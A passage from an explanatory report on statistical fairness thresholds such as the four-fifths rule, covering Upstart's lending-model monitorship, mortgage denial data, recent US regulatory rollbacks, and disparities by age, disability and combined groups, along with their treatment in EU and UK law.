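### Interest rates and unknown race

The ratio works only for yes-or-no decisions, so the monitor needed another measure for interest rates. It divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary among all applicants. A result above 0.30 counted as practically significant. If the standard deviation were six percentage points, one group could pay an average of 1.8 points more without exceeding that threshold. On a $10,000 loan, that is about $180 in extra interest in the first year. The monitor again justified its threshold on the grounds that many lenders use it.

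Outside the mortgage market, lenders usually don't know an applicant's race, so the monitor used Upstart's estimates of race, based on surnames and where people live. An applicant with a 50% probability of being Black and 50% of being white counts as half an applicant in each group.

Such estimates can hide a gap in approval rates. In an extreme case, a lender has 50 Black and 50 white applicants, gives each a 50% probability of being Black and a 50% probability of being white, and approves 20 of the Black applicants and 40 of the white ones. The true ratio is 0.50, but the estimated approval rate is 60% for both groups, so the estimated ratio is 1. Real names and addresses carry more information about race than this, but an estimated ratio of 0.89 or 0.91 is still less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

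The monitor found that, in early 2021, only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but their ratio was above the cut-off. The monitor chose not to adjust for credit history or other measures of risk, because adjusting would have treated those measures as justified when another way of assessing risk might work as well and exclude fewer people.

### A mortgage lender at the limit

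Suppose a mortgage lender approves 90% of white applicants and 72% of Black applicants. The ratio is exactly 0.8, so the lender passes a test that flags only lower ratios. But it denies 10% of white applicants and 28% of Black applicants, so Black applicants are 2.8 times as likely to be denied. To pass with a cut-off of 0.9, the lender would have to approve at least 81% of Black applicants, who could still be 1.9 times as likely as white applicants to be denied.

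Actual mortgage data look much like this example. The table uses denial rates from the National Consumer Law Center's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin* (2025), Garcia and Garriga's *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (2026), and CSBS's *FFIEC Publishes 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending*. The ratios are calculated from those rates and treat every application that was not denied as approved.

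| Applications | White denial rate | Black denial rate | Ratio of approvals | Ratio of denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender in the example | 10% | 28% | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| All loan purposes, 2008 | 26.6% | 49.4% | 0.69 | 1.86 |
| All loan purposes, 2024 | 14.0% | 27.4% | 0.84 | 1.96 |
| Home purchase, 2018–2024 | 12.1% | 27.2% | 0.83 | 2.25 |
| Conventional home purchase, 2023 | 5.8% | 16.6% | 0.89 | 2.86 |

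All the recent figures pass at 0.8 and fail at 0.9. The choice between these two common cut-offs therefore determines whether the US mortgage market as a whole has a disparity worth investigating.

The ratio of Black to white approval rates rose from 0.69 in 2008 to 0.84 in 2024, so a clear fail at the 0.8 threshold became a pass. Over the same period, Black applicants went from 1.86 to 1.96 times as likely as white applicants to be denied. Denial rates fell sharply for both races, and the gap between them shrank from 23 percentage points to 13, but the white rate fell proportionally more. Conventional loans, those without government backing, have both the highest approval ratio and the highest denial ratio in the table.

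The denial rate for Hispanic applicants was 20.1% in 2024. Their approval rate was 0.93 times that of white applicants, which passes at either cut-off, but they were 1.44 times as likely to be denied.

None of these figures shows how much of the gap comes from differences in applicants' finances. Garcia and Garriga, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compared Black and white applicants who had similar recorded finances and applied to the same lenders. Black applicants were still 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied. In their paper's abstract, they attribute at most 41% of the gap to the characteristics in the public data, but in the introduction they put the limit at 30%. The public data leave out credit scores, savings and job stability, so the unexplained part may reflect differences in those as well as unequal treatment.

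The same study found that denial rates rise sharply when an applicant's debt payments exceed 50% of income. Higher interest rates raise monthly payments and push more people over that line. Suppose a lender approves 88% of white and 72% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.82. Interest rates then rise, and the lender's debt limit excludes another 4% of white applicants and 9% of Black applicants. The approval rates fall to 84% and 63%, and the ratio falls to 0.75, so the lender fails the test without having changed its model. That could be a good reason to reconsider the debt limit, but a regulator who compared this year's ratio with last year's might wrongly conclude that the lender had begun to treat people differently.

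### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Disparate-impact analysis in lending has followed the same three steps as in employment. The last step is to check whether the lender could meet its legitimate needs with less disparate impact, which is a different standard from a fixed ratio. A lender using a model with a ratio of 0.93 is turning people away for no benefit if an equally accurate alternative has a ratio of 0.98. But a lender may be entitled to keep a model with a ratio of 0.75 if there is no workable alternative. This step needs no fixed tolerance for the gap in approvals, but someone has to decide how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce that gap.

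The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes a search of this kind. The team used an optimisation program to try many subsets of Upstart's variables, and also adjusted the settings that control training. It measured accuracy and approval ratios for each version. It would not recommend a version that pushed another group's approval ratio below 0.90 to a statistically significant extent.

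Upstart measured accuracy with an error score that combined mistakes in predicting default and early repayment. It divided past borrowers into equal parts, trained the model on all but one, tested it on the part left out, and repeated this until it had used every part for testing. Using five parts, the monitor estimated that the average score had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor treated an alternative model as accurate enough if its average error was no more than 10 points higher than the original's.

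Two of the alternatives show what was at stake.

| Compared with the original | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Both models improved the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants. Model 4 would have brought every group to at least 0.90, the cut-off that had prompted the search for alternatives, but its error score was outside the monitor's limit, so the monitor preferred Model 2.

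The monitor also checked whether the alternatives would lead to more loans to people who could not repay. Model 2 was as good as the original at predicting default. Model 4 missed more of the borrowers who defaulted, but it was also less likely to predict default for people who would repay.

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished. The monitor therefore recommended the method for future models instead of recommending Model 2 itself.

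### How much accuracy is too much to lose?

Upstart objected to the way the monitor compared models. Suppose the original model's error scores on five groups of borrowers are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and an alternative's are 5 points higher on each. The original's average is 100, with a standard error of about 7, so the monitor would accept the alternative's average of 105 even though it did worse on every group. Upstart looks at the differences between models' scores on the same borrowers, which would reveal the consistent 5-point gap.

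Upstart is right that its method is better at detecting a real difference. The monitor replied that a real difference can be too small to matter, and that Upstart had already accepted this much uncertainty when it started using the original model. The Boston hair-test case involved the same argument about statistical and practical significance, but here the dispute was about accuracy, and the company wanted a small but consistent difference to count.

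The monitor had some evidence for its view. It built an alternative model whose error score was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model's on loans from the same period as the training data. On loans from early 2019, after that period, the alternative was only 0.4 points worse and beat the baseline on two of five parts of the data. This was not a clean test, because the team had used some of the later data to choose which variables to drop.

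The lower profit is harder to dismiss because Upstart relies on money from banks and investors, who could go elsewhere if their returns fell. The monitor accepted that a court might count the estimated 3.6% drop against Model 2. But that estimate assumes the original model's predictions were exactly right, and the monitor's tests suggested that the model overpredicted default. Nobody knows whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so neither side could settle the question with Upstart's data.

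The monitor found no agency or court that had set a numerical limit on how much accuracy a lender must give up to adopt an alternative model. Some lenders set their own, for example by rejecting an alternative if a standard measure of accuracy falls by 5%. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's limit, and the two sides still disagreed when the monitorship ended in 2024. Relman Colfax argued that requiring an alternative to be exactly as accurate as the original would leave lenders with little to adopt, because developers have already tuned the original to score as well as possible on the chosen measure. That seems right, and it means that a lender that requires equal accuracy can search diligently for years without changing its model.

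Using a ratio to trigger the search also has a drawback, because a lender with a ratio of 0.91 never has to run it. A lender that already has the software could run it every time it retrains its model, whatever the ratio.

### Credit rules since 2025

The legal reason for these searches is now weaker for many loans, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau proposed the change in November 2025 and adopted it as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

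Regulation B had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB now argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not allow such a test. NCLC replies that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently taken the opposite view for 50 years. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether judges will accept the bureau's reading.

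The rule made less difference to the bureau's own work, because the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), it was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, and a ratio of 0.7 would not be such evidence.

Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The biggest changes are therefore likely to be in credit cards, car loans and personal loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). These include the kind of loan Upstart's monitor examined. The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders can use to extend credit to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed one as another way to reduce its disparities.

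Opponents have gone to court at least twice. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside the CFPB* (2026) reports that consumer groups had sued by the start of June. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second case, which the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. They are challenging the removal of disparate impact, the limits on special-purpose programmes and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging applicants.

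State law can still require lenders to justify a disparity. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

The same objection could apply to the search for less discriminatory models. The monitor's method does not give the model an applicant's race and uses the same model for every applicant, but the developer looks at results by race when choosing which model to use. A lender that adjusts its model just enough to reach 0.80 or 0.90 is aiming at a racial ratio, so it is more exposed to the objection than a lender that picks the less exclusionary of two equally accurate models and can defend its choice on accuracy alone.

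### Education and insurance

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include most public schools. In its Title VI manual, the Justice Department warned that the four-fifths rule does not suit every kind of disparity, even in employment. Watkins and Chen note that the department also described there how other agencies, including the Department of Education, relied on different kinds of statistical evidence.

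The rule would work badly for school discipline, for example. A school that suspends 5% of white pupils and 15% of Black pupils would pass, because 95% of white pupils and 85% of Black pupils avoid suspension, a ratio of 0.89.

On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations with immediate effect. National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) explains that statistics on unequal outcomes can still help prove intentional discrimination. The change matters more than a similar one would under Title VII, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals cannot sue for disparate impact under Title VI, so a pupil's family cannot bring such a case if the government doesn't.

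In insurance, IBM's AutoAI example applies the 0.8 to 1.25 band to the share of claims that a model approves. The band suits a yes-or-no decision about a claim, but it doesn't measure what customers pay. An insurer that accepts every applicant has an impact ratio of 1 even if it charges one group twice as much as another. As with Upstart's interest rates, an auditor would need a separate measure for prices, and a 20% tolerance for approvals doesn't help decide how large a price difference to allow.

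## Age, disability and combined groups: attributes the guidance did not cover

Fairness tools usually let a user test any attribute in the data, but the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) cover only race, colour, religion, sex and national origin (Section 1(B), as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations). Section 2(D) excludes employers' duties under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 and their duties towards disabled people under the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. The Guidelines therefore set no 80% threshold for age or disability.

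The guidance lists religion, but the records that employers must keep don't cover it, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio for Muslim or Jewish applicants.

In the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, the questions and answers that followed in 1979, the agencies explain that employers also need not calculate the ratio for a racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of both the labour force and the applicants. Employers with more than 100 employees must still keep records on such a group, but smaller employers need not.

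The Guidelines do not cover age, but an earlier EEOC regulation, quoted by Gutman, a professor at the Florida Institute of Technology, applied their standards to tests that disadvantaged older workers. The Supreme Court held in 2005 that employers need a weaker justification in age cases than under Title VII, and the EEOC amended its rules in *Disparate Impact and Reasonable Factors Other Than Age* (2012).

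### Where to draw the line for age

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, so 40 is the obvious place to divide applicants. But age is continuous, and the ratio depends on the dividing line. Take an employer with these results:

| Age | Applicants | Hired | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 40 to 49 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 50 to 59 | 60 | 24 | 40% |
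| 60 and over | 40 | 11 | 27.5% |

An auditor could compare older and younger applicants in at least three ways:

| Dividing line | Rate for younger applicants | Rate for older applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 47.5% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 53.3% | 35% | 0.66 |
| 60 | 51.1% | 27.5% | 0.54 |

The employer easily passes the four-fifths test when the older group starts at age 40 but fails badly when it starts at 50, because applicants in their forties are selected often enough to offset the low selection rate among those 50 and over.

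The age that separates the younger group from the older one can change the result of the four-fifths test, even if the chance of being hired declines steadily with age. Suppose applicants are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 65, and the chance of being hired starts at 60% at age 20 and falls by half a percentage point a year. The ratio of the older group's hiring rate to the younger group's is 0.81 if the groups are divided at 25 and 0.78 if they are divided at 60. The difference between the two rates is 11.25 percentage points in both cases.

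US courts disagree about whether a worker can base an age discrimination claim on an age cutoff above 40, such as 50. *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (Third Circuit, 2017) concerned a maker of car glass that dismissed about 100 salaried employees in March 2009. The heads of individual units chose whom to dismiss, without written guidelines. Several of the dismissed employees, all over 50, argued that the process had harmed their age group more. The district court ruled that the law did not allow such a claim, but the Third Circuit reversed that ruling.

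The judges relied on two Supreme Court decisions. In 1996 the Court had held that the Act bans discrimination because of age, not discrimination against the class of people over 40, so a 56-year-old could sue even if his replacement was also over 40. In 1982 it had considered a Connecticut agency that promoted Black employees at a higher rate overall but used a written test that they failed more often. The Court held that the good overall result did not excuse the test. By the same reasoning, an employer can't defend itself against a 55-year-old's claim by showing that it treats 42-year-olds well.

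Three other appeals courts had rejected age subgroups: the Second Circuit in 1989, the Sixth in an unpublished 1991 opinion and the Eighth in 1999. The Second Circuit objected that any plaintiff could define a "sub-group" starting at their own age and claim that it had been disadvantaged. The Eighth Circuit feared that employers planning layoffs would have to equalise results across a virtually infinite number of age groups, and would end up choosing people by age to do so. McAllister (2019) calls the question unsettled.

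The Third Circuit answered that judges can exclude manipulated statistics without barring the whole claim. An expert can check whether a result holds at several dividing lines, or use a model that treats age as continuous and so needs no line. The court also accepted a limit proposed by the EEOC and the plaintiffs, that a subgroup can have a lower age boundary but not an upper one. A worker could compare everyone over 50 with everyone younger, but could not pick out ages 50 to 55.

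That answer works for a court weighing expert evidence but helps much less with a fixed ratio, because an auditor who tries every age cutoff from 40 to 65 makes 26 comparisons and will often find at least one ratio below 0.8.

The parties in *Karlo* argued about a smaller version of this problem. The plaintiffs' expert had tested five age groups. The company's expert wanted to apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The results were not significant at the resulting 1% threshold. The plaintiffs' expert replied that he had tested a few logical age steps rather than searching for a result, and that nearly all were significant at the usual level. The Third Circuit held that leaving out the correction did not automatically make his evidence inadmissible, and sent the question back to the district court.

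Both experts were partly right. Running five tests does make a chance finding more likely than running one, but the correction is stricter than it needs to be when the groups overlap. Everyone over 55 is also over 50, so these tests tend to give similar results.

A disparity also has weaker consequences in age cases. The employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if it could have achieved its goals another way. Congress allowed for this because age is sometimes relevant to whether a person can do a job.

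Job applicants may have no such claim. Constangy's *No "disparate impact" claim for older applicants, court says* reports that the Seventh Circuit ruled, by eight votes to four, that only existing employees can sue for disparate impact under the Act. HR Dive reports that a federal judge in California ruled the other way in 2026, letting applicants pursue their claim against Workday, whose software screens job applications. In July the judge refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

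The central question in the Workday suit is whether the software has a disparate impact on applicants over 40, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The employer in the example would pass the four-fifths rule on that comparison.

### Why a group rate can miss disability discrimination

A selection test affects disabled applicants differently depending on their disability. A timed typing test may exclude someone with arthritis but make no difference to someone who is deaf.

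An employer might use an online game to measure applicants' memory. If 500 of 1,000 applicants without disabilities pass, and 50 of 100 with disabilities do, the audit ratio is 1. But four of those 100 might be blind and unable to play the game. If the employer offered a spoken version and three of the four passed, the ratio would rise only to 1.06, although the employer had removed a complete barrier for blind applicants.

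The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bars employers from using tests that screen out a single disabled person or a class of disabled people, unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It also requires employers to provide reasonable accommodations, such as the spoken version of the game. An impact ratio does not show whether anyone asked for an accommodation or whether the employer refused it.

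The EEOC made this point in its May 2022 guidance on the Act and hiring software, where it also used the example of a blind applicant and a memory game. It warned that a vendor's claim to have removed bias may refer only to race, sex and similar attributes. Because every disability is different, one person may do badly on a test regardless of how well other disabled people do. The EEOC therefore told employers to take other steps, such as telling applicants how the tool works and how to request an accommodation.

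The EEOC took the guidance off its website in January 2025, but employers' duties under the Act stayed the same.

A low ratio for disabled applicants is still worth investigating, and the Act allows evidence about a class of people, so an employer could, for instance, compare blind applicants with sighted ones. But such groups are tiny, and many applicants don't disclose a disability. The figures are also becoming scarcer. Federal contractors used to invite applicants to report disabilities on a standard form, but had to stop using it by 21 September 2026, according to DLA Piper's *US federal*.

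### Combined groups

An employer can pass separate tests for race and sex while hiring people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at a much lower rate than others. For example, an employer receives 100 applications from each of four groups and hires 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 35 Black women. The ratio of hiring rates is 0.85 both for women compared with men and for Black applicants compared with white applicants. The ratio is 0.70 for Black women compared with any of the other three groups.

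The agencies decided in 1979 not to require this last comparison. They thought that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex was unlikely to have one on a group defined by both. The example shows that it can, at least if "no adverse impact" means a ratio above 0.8. The EEOC did expect employers to keep records that would reveal such a pattern, and warned that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination.

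New York's audit law requires ratios for combined groups, and Fairlearn compares the lowest rate with the highest across however many groups the user defines. Both can find the disparity that the agencies' method would miss. They also produce many more false alarms, because chance alone tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest rates as the number of groups grows.

Assume that an employer has five groups of 100 applicants and that everyone has a 30% chance of being hired. The standard error of each group's rate is

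√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

With five groups of 100, the highest and lowest rates will on average be about 1.16 standard errors above and below 30%, or about 35% and 25%, which gives a ratio near 0.7. Even though the employer treats everyone alike, there is about an 83% chance that its lowest rate will be less than 80% of its highest. With two groups, the chance would be about 30%.

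A New York audit has 14 combinations of race and sex. With 14 groups of this size, the expected highest and lowest rates are about 38% and 22%, and the ratio is a little under 0.6. With five groups, each would need about 700 applicants to keep the chance of a false alarm down to 5%.

The agencies' one safeguard for small numbers was to disregard a low ratio if hiring one different person would reverse which group came out ahead. It does little here, because moving one job from the luckiest group to the unluckiest changes their rates from 35% and 25% to 34% and 26%. The same group is still ahead, and the ratio is still only 0.76.

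### Corrections and what they hide

**Pooling groups** gives larger samples but can hide the bad treatment of one group. In the earlier example with white, Asian and Black applicants, the ratio was 0.84 for Black applicants alone but 1.02 for Asian and Black applicants combined.

**Adjusted significance tests** keep the groups separate but require stronger evidence. Five groups form ten pairs, so the Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold for each pair from 5% to 0.5%. If one group's true hiring rate is 15% and another's is 30%, with 100 applicants in each, an ordinary test of that pair will detect the difference about 72% of the time. The corrected test will detect it about 39% of the time, so the audit will usually miss it even though one group is hired at half the rate of the other.

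The agencies preferred the ratio partly because significance tests often miss real differences in small samples. Correcting for the number of groups tested makes that problem worse.

An auditor can lose less by first running a single test of whether the five rates vary more than chance would explain. If they do, the auditor still has to work out which group is affected.

Minimum group sizes exclude the groups whose ratios are least reliable. The 2% rule is a crude minimum because it depends on a group's share rather than its numbers. A group of three applicants out of 100 is above the limit, though its selection rate tells us almost nothing. A group of 150 out of 10,000 is below it, if the group is also under 2% of the local labour force. If the employer hired 30% of everyone else and none of those 150 people, chance would not be a credible explanation, but the Guidelines would not require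 the employer to calculate the ratio.

A minimum number of applicants would be better than a minimum percentage, but it would still leave out the smallest groups. The auditor would need another way to examine how the employer treats those groups, such as reading their applications or testing the software with matched résumés.

### Thresholds in EU and UK law

Neither EU nor UK law has a four-fifths rule. EU directives on equal treatment prohibit a neutral rule that puts people with a protected attribute at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary to achieve it. The directives allow statistics as evidence but set no minimum disparity. The lawyers the *fairmodels* developer consulted were right that there was no European threshold to use.

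In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) found no consistent threshold in the case law of the European Court of Justice. The Court has used phrases such as "considerably smaller" and left national judges to decide what they mean in each case.

One of the European Court of Justice's best-known cases came from Britain, where employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985 about 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89. The Court doubted in 1999 that this gap was large enough on its own, but said that a smaller disparity might suffice if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, the House of Lords accepted that the persistent gap amounted to a disparity, but decided that the government had justified the rule.

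British courts have found indirect discrimination at even higher ratios. In a 1998 case about a new work roster on the London Underground, all 2,023 male train operators could comply, as could 20 of the 21 women, a ratio of 0.95. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding of indirect discrimination against the remaining woman, a single mother. It held that the tribunal was entitled to consider how few women did the job, and also the common knowledge, not reflected in the operator figures, that women are more likely than men to be bringing up children alone.

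UK law also avoids the American dispute over age subgroups, because the Equality Act 2010 protects people of any age and lets a claimant define an age group by a single age or a range. In *Essop*, a 2017 Supreme Court case about a civil service promotion test, the dividing age was 35. Older candidates passed at 0.37 times the rate of younger ones, and ethnic minority candidates at 0.40 times the rate of white ones. Both ratios are far below four-fifths, but the Court did not need the rule. It held that the claimants did not have to prove why the test disadvantaged their group.

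The EU's AI Act (2024) will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it doesn't specify an acceptable ratio either.

Because of this flexibility, a developer can't know in advance which disparities a judge will accept. Wachter and colleagues propose a common statistic to make the evidence more consistent. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those accepted, among applicants who are similar in relevant ways. If women are 50% of the rejected applicants and 40% of the accepted ones, the statistic shows a disparity. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave it to judges to decide whether the disparity is large enough to be unlawful.

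### The case for one tolerance for every attribute

A reasonable argument for using 0.8 for every group is that protection should not depend on who is harmed. A company that accepted a ratio of 0.7 for disabled applicants but required 0.9 for women would appear to value disabled people less. Separate limits also give the company more opportunities to choose convenient ones.

But applying the same threshold to every attribute doesn't protect everyone equally. A ratio of 1 did not protect the blind applicants who could not play the memory game. A 62-year-old's protection depends on whether the auditor sets the age cutoff at 40 or 60, a choice that seldom arises for sex.

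The same tolerance also produces more false alarms for small groups, and an employer who gets used to ignoring those warnings may ignore one that reflects a real disparity.

The argument also treats 0.8 as an amount of harm that all groups should have to accept equally. The agencies rejected that reading in 1979 for the groups they did cover. When asked whether the rule meant they would "tolerate up to 20% discrimination", they answered no, because unlawful discrimination may be present whatever the difference in selection rates.
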